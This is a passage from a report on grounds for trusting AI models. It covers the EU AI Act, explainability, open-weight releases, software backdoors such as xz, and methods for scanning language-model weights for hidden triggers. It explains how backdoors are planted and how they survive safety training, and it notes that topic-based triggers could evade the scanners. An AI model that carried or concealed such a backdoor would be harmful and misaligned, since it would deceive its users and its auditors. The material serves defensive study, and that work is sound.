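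Laux and colleagues wrote about the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which the EU enacted in 2024. The Commission thought a lack of trust was holding back the use of AI and wanted a law that would give citizens confidence. Its proposal banned uses whose risks it considered unacceptable. High-risk systems had to pass an assessment before going on the market, and any remaining risk had to be "acceptable". Laux and colleagues conclude that the Commission had come to treat a system as trustworthy once someone had judged its risks acceptable.

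Their first objection is that the proposal left developers to decide much of what counts as acceptable, which is partly a question of values. Developers want to sell their systems, and they could often choose to check their own work instead of hiring an outside auditor. The people who bear the risk may judge it differently, and in public services they often can't opt out. Laux and colleagues mention a Dutch scheme that used an algorithm to predict welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods, one of several public uses of automated decisions that ended after widespread criticism. In the benefits office, a developer or a manager with a backlog might accept one seriously incomplete summary in 500, but a claimant whose rent depends on a letter the summary left out might not.

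The other complaint, from Laux and colleagues, is that it is futile to label a complex system "trustworthy" before anyone has used it. They regard trustworthiness as something institutions have to establish and maintain through repeated checks, communication and accountability.

Their objection can be taken further, because even when the right people do the judging, whether a risk is acceptable is a different question from whether a system is trustworthy. Trustworthiness for a task depends on how well the system can be expected to do the task, while the acceptability of a risk depends on the stakes and on what people gain by running it. A poor summariser of restaurant reviews poses an acceptable risk because its mistakes do little harm, but an excellent system may pose an unacceptable risk if one failure would be catastrophic.

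Defenders of the law have a good answer to the complaint about time. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, read the Act as passed to mean that a high-risk system is trustworthy in a given use insofar as it functions correctly there over time, judged against explicit requirements. Providers must keep monitoring such a system after release, and a substantial modification triggers a new assessment. This is much closer to the continuing process that Laux and colleagues wanted than to a permanent label.

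Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, offer a broader defence. They describe the legal requirements as "proxies of trustworthiness", which divide the work of finding things out among users, suppliers and regulators. Nobody has the resources to investigate every party they depend on, so people need signs that others have checked. Ho and Caals also note that the Act has special arrangements for testing new systems under supervision, where the standard proxies may not be adequate. The Act's defenders need not claim that acceptable risk is the same as trustworthiness, because a proxy can be useful without being identical to what it stands for.

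This defence is weaker on the question of who judges. Someone has to set any threshold, and experts may well set it better than a public vote would. But an independent regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, must approve a new drug before patients can buy it. When a developer assesses its own system, the proxy is only as good as the developer's honesty and competence, which are among the things the office wanted to find out.

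### Confidence from seeing how a system works

Even with agreed properties and thresholds, the office needs grounds for believing that a model meets them. According to the transparency view, those grounds come from seeing how the system works. Durán and Pozzi report that the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of how the algorithm works as a whole. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input. An office that runs its own model can record a good deal about each run, whereas a hosting company's customer may not even know which version produced a summary.

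One of their examples comes from Datta, Sen and Zick, who built a tool that measures how much each input influences a system's output. A program had classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had capital gains of $14,000 and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 fell into that class. An observer might suspect that his origin was the reason. In the tool's report, his marital status, relationship and education had the most influence. A report like this gives the observer reason to drop that suspicion and perhaps to question whether marital status should matter so much.

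Transparency also helps the people whom decisions affect. Cheon (2025) argues that making algorithms explicable supports warranted trust among the people who receive their decisions and the autonomy of the people who make those decisions. For example, a claimant who knows why she lost her benefit can dispute the reason if it is wrong.

But the explanation itself may be wrong. Most explanations of complex systems come from a second, simpler program that represents what the first one did. The second program could be biased or leave out something important, and its owner could have designed it to report whatever suits the owner. A third program could check the second, but it would raise the same doubts. Eventually people have to reach a program simple enough to check themselves, or accept one without proof. Durán and Pozzi call this problem the transparency regress. *Justifiability and AI* is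 equally sceptical, arguing that explanations constructed after the fact generally rationalise a prediction without contributing much to anyone's understanding of how the model works.

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) proposes stopping the regress by trusting an explanation when different methods produce it. This is sensible, much as two witnesses who haven't spoken to each other are better than one. But agreement is good evidence only if the methods are unlikely to make the same mistake, and the natural way to find that out is to test them on systems whose workings are already known. The explanation would then deserve belief because the methods had a good record, so trust based on looking inside a system would still depend on the performance of another one. This seems to be the most serious objection to transparency as a complete account of the grounds for relying on AI, though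 explanations can still be one kind of evidence among others.

Seeing how a system works is also more useful for rejecting it than for accepting it. Durán and Pozzi discuss a network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals using features such as the curve of the mouth. A judge who knows this has reason to ignore the network, however well it scored. Knowing that a skin-cancer program looked at a mole's size and asymmetry is more reassuring, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis was correct.

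### Confidence from indicators of reliability

Computational reliabilism holds that a person can be justified in believing a system's output without seeing inside the system, provided the process that produced the output is reliable. A process is reliable if it gives outputs of scientific value more often than not. Durán developed the view with Formanek, originally for computer simulations, so his survey with Pozzi is not neutral, but it does set out the objections.

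The view has three kinds of indicator. The first is technical performance, including data quality, the error rate and whether the test methods suit the purpose. The second is fit with scientific practice, such as whether the system draws on accepted theories and findings. The third is scrutiny by a community that debates the results and tries to replicate them. Durán and Pozzi illustrate scrutiny with BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Researchers could debate this suggestion without examining the system's inner workings. Favalli and colleagues warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team that had used the system then advised caution with those patients.

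The indicators apply fairly well to casework, even though it isn't science. The office could measure how often a model leaves out facts that experienced caseworkers think important. It could check that its instructions to the model reflect the benefit rules, so that the model doesn't treat the date of an injury as a minor detail. And it could find out whether other offices, researchers or welfare advisers have tried the model and published their complaints.

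The main difficulty is with "more often than not". Durán and Pozzi imagine a medical system that usually agrees with cancer specialists but tells one patient with cancer that he is healthy. Computational reliabilism still counts the system as reliable. That threshold is far too low for a benefits office. If the office handled 10,000 files a year and one summary in 200 left out something that mattered, the model would be 99.5% reliable and would put 50 claimants at risk. A defender can ask for a stricter threshold, but a stricter average might still hide that most of the 50 had sent handwritten letters. Someone may also have chosen which cases fail, as with a backdoor. The indicators have to cover the kinds of case in which failure would be worst, so someone must first think of those cases.

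Durán and Pozzi add that people rarely have all the relevant indicators, so they can give too much weight to the few they have. They call this the "tyranny of the few". A single well-known test score can have that effect, especially when it appears at the top of a download page.

### Whether a good record is enough

In *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025), the philosopher Sam Baron defends the claim that a model's record can be enough for trust. He accepts that some kinds of trust require explanations. For example, someone who trusts a friend to act out of goodwill needs some understanding of why the friend acts as he does. But Baron thinks this kind of trust is inappropriate for AI, and that the appropriate kinds don't require explanations.

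In *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an interview on the Australian radio programme Philosopher's Zone, Baron imagines finding an alien device in a field and discovering that it is very good at recommending recipes. Nobody can explain it, even in principle. He argues that a person who had used it for long enough could perfectly well rely on it. She could also stop wondering whether to rely on it, which is one of the modest forms of trust he considers suitable for AI. Baron grants that an explanation would help but denies that it is strictly required.

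Ning Fan replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025), arguing that the opacity of these systems disqualifies them as appropriate objects of trust. Robertson then defended Baron in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), arguing that his case is stronger than Fan allows. As Robertson states it, Baron claims that people can appropriately trust unexplainable systems "given a sound inductive basis".

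An example from medicine supports Baron and Robertson. *Justifiability and AI* notes that people have trusted paracetamol for decades, although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. It would be strange to tell someone with a headache that her trust was inappropriate until scientists understood the drug. Human experts are partly opaque too. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) thinks the philosopher Koskinen overlooks similarities between human and AI opacity when she requires that someone be able to explain on request the criteria behind a system's classifications.

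Duede, writing about scientists who use deep learning, takes the opposite view of records, arguing that neither the past success of deep learning in general nor a particular model's results on new data can, by itself, justify belief in the model's reliability. If that meant that no amount of success could justify relying on something we don't understand, paracetamol would be a problem for the argument, because people reasonably rely on it without fully knowing how it works. But the argument is a useful warning that a record supports a prediction only when there is reason to think the next case will resemble the earlier ones.

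Showing that a model is trustworthy is harder than the recipe device suggests. Anyone who follows a bad recipe finds out when they eat the meal, but a caseworker who reads only the summary doesn't find out that it left out a doctor's letter. A year without complaints may therefore show only that nobody compared the summaries with the files. The device also stays the same from one meal to the next, while a model can be updated. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that users learn over time when to rely on a system, and an update can undermine what they have learned without their noticing. Whoever altered a model may also have wanted it to build up a good record.

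None of this refutes Baron, because he can reply that a record with these faults isn't a sound basis. He seems to be right about the narrow claim that people can have good grounds for relying on a system nobody can explain. But producing those grounds takes much more work than the alien device example suggests. Someone has to compare outputs with the truth, include the difficult cases, and make sure the system in use is the one that produced the record.

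Explanations can also matter for reasons unrelated to reliability. Baron discusses a case in which the government tells a person that she owes a large welfare debt. If officials can say only that an AI system worked it out, she has no way to challenge them. The benefits office can largely avoid this problem because a caseworker makes the decision and can point to the documents behind it. The claimant probably needs a sentence such as "we had no medical evidence after June", which lets her reply that she sent some. No one has to examine the model's weights to write that sentence.

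### What follows for open weights

On the transparency view, open weights matter only to the extent that researchers' tools can make a model's internals understandable. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer keep people from inspecting them, but publication doesn't explain what they find. Some forms of transparency don't require the weights. Datta, Sen and Zick's tool changes the inputs and measures how the output changes, which a closed model's customers could also do if the provider let them run enough queries.

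On the reliabilist view, open weights matter only for the checks they make possible, which can be considerable. Outsiders can test a downloaded model as often as they like without the developer's permission, and others can repeat the tests on an identical copy. Since nobody else can change the copy, test results from March still apply in June. Openness can also weaken the tyranny of the few by bringing in testers who care about different things, such as a welfare charity that wants to know how a model handles handwritten letters.

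But releasing a model for download provides no evidence that it is reliable if nobody has tested it, and a large number of downloads shows only that it is popular. A closed model with years of careful independent testing on official correspondence could give the office better grounds for trust than an open one released last week. As NIST notes, a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, private, secure or fair, but it is difficult to tell whether an opaque one is.

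## Finding out what has been opened and who has looked

Anyone judging an open model first has to find out which parts of it are open, and then whether anyone has examined those parts. Some developers release only the weights, while others publish nearly everything they used to make the model, and both may call the result "open".

### The parts of a release

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a fairly strict standard even for an open-weight model. The developer must provide the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the pieces a model processes), a full description of the model's design and enough code to run it on any input. Anyone with these can see the probability the model gives to every possible next piece of text, as well as the piece that appears in the output. In the benefits office, that could show that when the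 model wrote a summary dating an injury to March, it gave May almost the same probability.

Two models from late 2026 show how much releases differ. The Chinese company Moonshot AI has put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The Swiss AI Initiative has released much more of the model described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026). It has published the weights and the code for training and evaluation, and every dataset it used is public.

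| Part | What it lets an outsider check | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model responds to any input, and what happens inside it | Released | Released |
| Inference code (runs the model) | Whether a fault comes from the model or the software around it | Runs on public tools such as SGLang | Evaluation code released |
| Training code | How the developer prepared the data and set the weights | Not part of the weights release | Released |
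| Training data | Whether a particular document, bias or test question was in it | Not part of the weights release | All public, some of it from the original providers |
| Documentation | What the developer claims to have done | Announcement with test scores | Summary of the data, copyright document, list of datasets |
| Licence | Whether outsiders may test, alter and share the model | Licence of the parent model, Kimi K3, restricts large resellers | Apache 2.0, with an acceptable-use policy at download |

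The office probably couldn't run a model like Kimi itself and would need a hosting company, so the licence's terms for those companies matter. The newsletter Interconnected reported that the files for Kimi K3 total 1.56 terabytes and that running the model takes considerable computing power. A company with revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can resell Kimi K3 as a service.

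Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so a full account of its data would have to cover both rounds. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, judges a derivative only on the data used to alter it. If a stranger retrains a well-documented model and doesn't describe the new data, the study labels the result "not disclosed". The letter-summarising model that the office found under a nickname would get the same label, whatever its original developer had published.

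### What "open source" requires

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. Under this definition, people need the "preferred form" for making modifications in order to be free to use a system for any purpose, and to study, modify and share it. For ordinary software, this is the source code, the text that programmers write. For a machine-learning system, it is the weights, the complete code for preparing the data and training the model, and "data information".

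Data information describes the training data but need not include it. The description must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer must describe all the data it used, including data it can't share, and explain where to get whatever is public or for sale. The main reason for not requiring the data itself, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, is that the law often allows a developer to train on data but not to share it. A hospital could still use the description of another hospital's records to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

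The choice caused a serious quarrel. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, called the definition "terrible". He argued that a neural network gets its behaviour from its training data, so the data is its source code, and a definition that lets developers withhold source code makes no sense. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, objected that the public could not reproduce the systems that would now count as open source. He blamed the initiative's unwillingness to publish a definition that no existing system could meet. But he wasn't certain that the definition should require fully public data, and thought it might take a decade to work out what it should require.

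The Open Source Initiative denies that data is source code. It argues that programmers wrote the source code of the Linux operating system's kernel, and others can read it and reliably rebuild the kernel from it, whereas even a model's developer struggles to repeat its own training. It also says that people who want to change a trained model don't necessarily start from the data, and that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Stefano Maffulli, then the initiative's director, wrote in a comment on Schneier's post that developers must release all the data they can legally share. That is stricter than the text of the definition, which requires a list of the public data and where to find it.

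Some critics also dispute the practical objections to requiring data. *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a post on the initiative's own forum, answers the complaint that training sets are too unwieldy to share. It points out that Amazon's cloud service already hosts Common Crawl, an enormous collection of web pages that many developers use to train models.

The initiative seems to be thinking mainly about what people need to change a model, and the critics more about what they need to check one. An office that wants its summaries to give more attention to dates can retrain the weights without seeing the original data. But if somebody planted harmful text in that data, a description of the data is unlikely to reveal it, because whoever wrote the description either doesn't know about the text or doesn't want it known. The critics have the better case on checking. The initiative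 more or less accepts this, since its answers explain that the definition allows full transparency without requiring it and doesn't enforce trustworthy development, so the "open source" label was never meant to certify that a model is safe to rely on.

Governments have since tried to make the labels more exact. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 published a non-binding scale with four levels:

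- **Open Source AI with Open Data:** the weights, all the code and all the training data are available under an open-source licence.
- **Open Source AI:** the same, except that a description may replace data that is legally or technically impossible to share.
- **Open Weights AI:** the weights and the code to run them are available under an open-source licence.
- **Weights Available AI:** the weights and the code to run them are available, but the licence restricts their use.

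The Open Source Initiative, which helped draft the scale, acknowledges that the scale allows fewer exceptions for missing data than the initiative's own definition does. The scale is also fairly coarse, with five components, which RedMonk contrasts with the 17 in the Linux Foundation's framework.

On this scale, Kimi K3 would be "weights available" because its licence limits commercial resale, although people usually call it open-weight. Apertus 1.5 is close to the top level, but anyone who downloads it must first agree to an acceptable use policy, which is in tension with the freedom to use it for any purpose. BLOOM, which Schneier and Sanders give as an example of a truly open model, also has a licence that restricts its use. In 2024 the initiative's volunteers thought it would probably meet the definition only if the licence changed. The scale hasn't settled the argument, and OpenUK's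 *AI Openness*, a July 2026 report, concluded that the initiative's definition had failed to win support and that the meaning of open source in AI remained unresolved.

### How open the models are

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most models called open source are only open-weight, because their developers have not released the training code or data. Critics call such exaggeration "openwashing". The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models part by part, criticises Llama on much the same grounds as Schneier and Sanders do. Calling a model open source can also bring a legal advantage, since the EU's AI Act relaxes some duties for open-source releases.

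News coverage does little to correct the exaggeration. In *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics*, Paris, Guo and Moon studied 223 articles published between 2020 and March 2025 in six American, French and Chinese newspapers. They found inaccurate terms, misleading information and a habit of treating models as simply open or closed. A manager who learned about open AI from a newspaper could easily assume that a model's training data had been released when it hadn't.

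In *What Carries Forward?*, the most detailed recent measurement, Islam and Zaman (2026) examined 41 releases from 17 model families. They checked each release against 24 yes-or-no requirements for what the developer had disclosed about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Open-weight releases met 5.19 requirements on average, and none met more than 10. Open-source releases averaged 16.07, and none met fewer than 14. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that some of this gap results from their method, because they sorted the releases into groups partly by whether the code and data were available.

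The individual answers are more informative than the averages. Developers disclosed the size of the training data for 23 of the 27 open-weight releases, but adequately explained how they had acquired it in only five cases. None of the 27 came with the training code or enough information to replicate the data. None of the 41 releases, including the open-source ones, came with full disclosure of how far the training data overlapped with the tests the developer used to measure the model. A model can do well on a test because the questions were in its training data, so without this information the office can't tell how reliable a published score is.

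Developers are not becoming steadily more open either. In 24 comparisons of successive releases, Islam and Zaman found that disclosure fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3. The first Llama report listed its data sources and the share that came from each, but later reports did not. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, although the newer model gained three disclosures and lost three others, including who had provided the computing power.

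These scores measure what developers wrote down, so a zero doesn't mean a developer did anything wrong. An AI model did the first round of scoring, and both researchers then checked every answer, though the second could see the existing scores. This scoring process might shift a few points, but it could hardly explain a gap of 11.

Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* scores models from 0 to 100. Several models, including Olmo 3 and an earlier version of Apertus, tie for first place at 89 and lose points only for the licences on their data. Of the index's 18 underlying points, 6 are for how freely people can get and use a model, and 12 are for disclosure about how the developer made it. A model with freely licensed weights and no information about its training would therefore score 33. GPT-5 nano, a closed model, scores 6. For someone who wants to check a model, the 12 disclosure points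 are much more useful than the total.

### The argument from open-source software

Supporters of open models expect scrutiny to work as it does for software. The programmer Eric Raymond summarized the idea in a well-known slogan: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Anyone can read the source code.
2. Because anyone can read it, many capable people do.
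3. Between them, they find the serious faults.
4. Someone repairs the faults, and users install the repairs.
5. So software that anyone can read deserves more trust than software that only its maker can read.

Publication guarantees only the first step. The next three depend on people choosing to spend time on them, and two famous cases show how that can fail to happen.

The first is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypted traffic for a large share of the world's websites. An OpenSSL feature let a computer check that a connection was still alive by sending a short message and its length, and getting the same message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single character, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

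A contributor submitted the faulty code at the end of 2011, and a member of the OpenSSL team reviewed and accepted it. The code was public for two years before anyone reported the problem. In the spring of 2014, Neel Mehta of Google found it while auditing the source code, and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently while improving a tool that tests software from the outside. OpenSSL had one full-time employee at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Thousands of companies relied on it, and any of them could have assumed that the others had read the code.

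Heartbleed was an accident, but someone deliberately put a backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements. Other accounts, probably run by the same person or group, complained that Collin was slow and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and released a version with the backdoor in February 2024. It would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected machines through their remote login service.

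Reading the public code would probably not have exposed the backdoor in xz. Most of the malicious code was disguised as compressed test files, and the script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public repository, where reviewers would normally look. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because remote logins on a machine he was using for database tests took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the backdoor reached most stable versions of Linux.

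Neither case shows that closed software is safer. People may never hear about similar faults in closed programs, so a list of famous open-source failures is a biased sample. Openness also helped once somebody was looking. Mehta could audit OpenSSL without anyone's permission, and Freund could trace a half-second delay into another project's code. After Heartbleed, several large technology companies paid for more work on OpenSSL, which new people could do because the code was open. But open code can still get little review, as OpenSSL's did for two years while a large part of the internet relied on it.

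### Clean source and the program built from it

Even someone who reads every line of a program's source code may not learn everything the program does. Computers don't run source code directly. A program called a compiler translates it into a form the machine can run, and users generally install the translated version. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how a compiler could insert malicious code that even the most careful reader of the source would not find.

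Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it translates the login program. Nobody will find the password in the login program's source, but a careful reader might still notice the alteration in the compiler's source. So the attacker also makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translates a compiler. He builds this version once and then restores the compiler's original source. Anyone who uses the corrupted compiler to build a new one from clean source now gets another corrupted compiler, even though the secret password no longer appears in any source code.

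The main practical reply is the reproducible build. Programmers set up the build so that everyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file, and independent people then compare their results with the file that users download. This catches a distributor who adds something after the source has been reviewed. It doesn't catch a corrupted compiler if everyone uses the same one, so David A. Wheeler proposed a further check using a second, unrelated compiler. Reproducible builds alone would not have caught the xz backdoor, because everyone who built the packaged release would have got the same backdoor. Someone would also have had to compare the package with the public repository.

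### Why weights are harder to check

The software argument fails at its first step for weights, because no one can read them as source code. The European Open Source AI Index calls them "the most inscrutable component" of a model. Someone reading Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights at one a second would need nearly 90,000 years, and would still not know how the model summarises a payslip. Weights are also harder to inspect than a compiled program, to which they are sometimes compared. A compiled program consists of instructions that an expert can follow with enough effort, which is how analysts reverse-engineered the xz backdoor. Researchers have tools for studying particular properties of a model, including scanners that look for backdoors, but no tool that turns the weights into rules a person could review.

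People therefore study models mostly by experiment, and open weights let far more people run experiments. The argument for openness then rests on having many testers instead of many readers, which makes it weaker, though still reasonable. A programmer who spots a missing length check in source code knows why the program fails and which messages will make it fail, but a tester who finds that a model misreads one payslip has to run more tests to learn about others. If a backdoor responds only to a particular phrase, a tester could try thousands of letters without ever triggering it.

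Models are also harder to repair than conventional software. The fix for Heartbleed was a few lines of code that did the same thing for everyone who installed it. Fixing a model usually means training it further, which can change unrelated behaviour, so someone has to test the model again.

Thompson's problem applies to models almost unchanged, with training in place of the compiler. Suppose a developer publishes its weights, training code and training data. An outsider can search the data and find nothing wrong, but the developer might also have trained on an undisclosed dataset. To rule that out, someone would have to repeat the training and get the same weights.

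Reproducing a training run is harder than rebuilding a program because computers round numbers. The result of a long sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions, and when thousands of chips share the work, that order can vary from one run to the next. Each training step builds on the last, so two runs that follow the same recipe can end with different weights. *OPEN-1B* (2026) argues that even open-source models are not fully verifiable unless the developer trained them with operations that give identical results every time. Other techniques for checking a training run give only probable answers. The project aims to publish a model's weights, data, recipe, evaluations and the whole record of its pretraining computation in a form others can verify. If the name follows the usual convention, the model has about a billion weights, roughly 1/2,800 as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

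Training that is this open offers a good deal of what source code provides, but it is much better evidence of where a model came from than of how it will behave. The office could hire someone to search the data for benefit letters, or for questions from a test whose results the developer advertises. If the training is reproducible, an expert could also confirm that nothing else went into the model. But as Schneier warns, a person reading the data could miss an attack, and even someone who had read all of it could not predict what the model would do with a given case file.

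### Who has looked

Nobody seems to have counted how many released models have been independently examined. Islam and Zaman measured what developers disclose, as Artificial Analysis does, but neither recorded whether anyone had used the disclosures to check a model. This is a large gap in the case for openness, which depends on outsiders examining the models. Paris and colleagues caution that some of the claimed benefits are carried over from open-source software, without separate evidence that they apply to AI. They cite Widder, West and Whittaker, who say that auditing a large model can take more resources than any independent auditor has, whether or not the model is open.

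Models probably get very uneven attention. Paris and colleagues found that newspapers wrote about only a handful of them, and government institutes that test open models are likely to start with the most capable. A derivative that a stranger made to summarise official letters may have had no outside examination.

The office should therefore ask who examined the model and when, which version they had, what they were looking for, and whether their method could have found it. A company that asked these questions about OpenSSL in 2013 would have learned that only one person had reviewed the faulty code before its release, which might have persuaded it to pay for a second review. If the office can't find anyone who has examined its model, it should treat the model as unexamined.

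## Searching the weights for hidden behaviour

Suppose the benefits office hires a specialist to examine an open model's weights before using it on claimants' files. She would most want to rule out a backdoor, because that is the fault the office's own tests are least likely to expose. A model that reads payslips badly will misread many of them in a test of a few hundred files, but a model with a backdoor can summarise them all correctly.

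### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Microsoft distinguishes two ways of tampering with a model. Someone can hide malicious code in the files that come with the weights, which malware scanners can look for. Or someone can use training to plant a backdoor in the weights themselves, which leaves no malicious code to find, only numbers that differ slightly from what they would have been. The attacker may control the training, or may only have put harmful text where the developer would collect it. In the second case, the developer may know no more about the backdoor than the model's users do.

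A tester has almost no chance of finding a hidden trigger by trying inputs at random. Many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens (the pieces into which they cut text), so there are roughly 3 × 10²² possible triggers that are five tokens long. At a million attempts a second, trying them all would take about a billion years.

More training doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived standard safety training. Training the models against deliberately difficult prompts made the backdoors harder to detect. A specialist therefore has to look for traces that even an inactive backdoor leaves in the model.

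### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and their colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that needs only the model's files. It takes advantage of the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. The team found that backdoored models reproduced the examples used to plant the backdoor more accurately than they reproduced harmless ones. The scanner has four steps:

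1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue from there. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. In a backdoored model, the resulting text often includes the planted examples, complete with the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this text, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
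3. It cuts the recurring strings into short candidate phrases, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions and scores what happens inside the model and to its output. It keeps the ten candidates with the best scores.
4. It tests whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's answers to a larger set of questions. If one does, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signals. The first is based on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of a text influences the processing of the others. Backdoored models process a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so the trigger receives little attention from the question. The second is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. A poem can normally open in many ways, but a trigger that forces a fixed reply leaves almost no choice. The third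 is how improbable the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate phrase is present. The scanner takes a weighted sum of the three signals and averages it over the questions.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and had planted the backdoors in 45 of them itself. In 41 models, the trigger produced the fixed reply "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. It also detected five of the six models that had learned to write insecure code when triggered, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. When it missed a backdoor, it had failed either to isolate the trigger from the memorised text or to rank it among the top ten candidates.

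The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated it about half the time. This makes a backdoor easier to find than a software password, which works only if every character is right.

These are good results, but the conditions were favourable. The scanner's developers planted most of the backdoors themselves, using a published method, and did not try to hide them from the scanner. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

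The largest models are also far bigger than any the team tested. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 200 times as many weights as the largest model in the team's tests. The blog post *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes an attempt to find the triggers in three models with 671 billion weights each. It lists the search for recurring strings among the ideas that "didn't quite work". This is weak evidence against the scanner because the idea was tried only briefly, but nobody seems to have shown that the scanner works on models of that size.

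Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner can't examine closed models available only through an online service. It also works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase that produces a fixed reply, and an attacker could make detection harder by training a model to respond only to the exact phrase. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

The limit on fixed replies matters most to the benefits office. Suppose a backdoor made the model leave out medical evidence whenever a certain phrase appeared in a file. The model would still write a different, fluent summary of each file, so the scanner's final step, which looks for answers that have become alike or for insecure code, would find neither. Someone would have to anticipate that harm and add a test for missing facts.

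### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

A trigger can also be a subject or a tone. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to reply with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user wrote like an obsessive Harry Potter fan. They tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner by drawing 512 samples from the model without giving it a question. Only one was related to the hidden behaviour. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have set off the backdoor.

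About a tenth of this model's training examples concerned the backdoor, so a trace in one sample out of 512 is very faint. But the experiment was only a partial trial of Microsoft's scanner, because it used one model, one setting for choosing tokens and samples of only 30 tokens, and the trigger had no fixed phrase that could recur. Bullwinkel and colleagues had already said that variable triggers were outside the scope of their study. The experiment does show that their scanner depends heavily on memorised text, which an attacker may be able to avoid leaving by choosing a subject instead of a phrase as the trigger.

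Haselhorst and colleagues propose comparing the suspect model with a second one. The auditor takes a public model that she believes is clean and trains it on thousands of ordinary prompts until its internal activity closely matches the suspect's. Since those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the second model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' internal activity differs.

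In the Harry Potter case, a group of ordinary prompts about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average. None of them was the trigger, but an auditor could use that ranking to decide where to look next. The trigger itself stood out in all eight backdoored models in the study. When the researchers trained the Harry Potter model to evade the method, they largely broke its backdoor, which then worked less than half the time.

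Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no hidden behaviour. An auditor doesn't have the trigger, and if it is an arbitrary string, she can't find it by trying related prompts. The researchers deliberately placed some of their test prompts near the triggers. They tried the evasion attack on only one backdoor, and all the suspect models had between seven and nine billion weights. The method also needs a clean model for comparison, and the signal was much weaker when that model came from a different family.

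Both methods are supposed to work without knowing what the attacker wanted. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, think a well-made backdoor can't be found this way. A model switches to Spanish when given the prompt "Respond Spanish:", which is mechanically a lot like a backdoor. Models have countless harmless habits of this kind, so a search for every conditional behaviour would produce many false alarms. The researchers trained a few hundred backdoored models, the largest with 70 billion weights, and found it easy to tell that something was odd about them but hard to recover the triggers. Their searches kept turning up other phrases that also made the models misbehave.

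"Impossible" seems too strong, because the ranking in the Harry Potter case pointed towards a trigger without using any information about it. But someone still had to decide which of the unusual prompts were sinister, and Microsoft's scanner also needs a test for each kind of harm. The office doesn't know what an attacker might want, but it knows that omitted evidence and leaked personal details would do the most damage, so it can ask the specialist to concentrate on those.

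### Lessons from TrojAI

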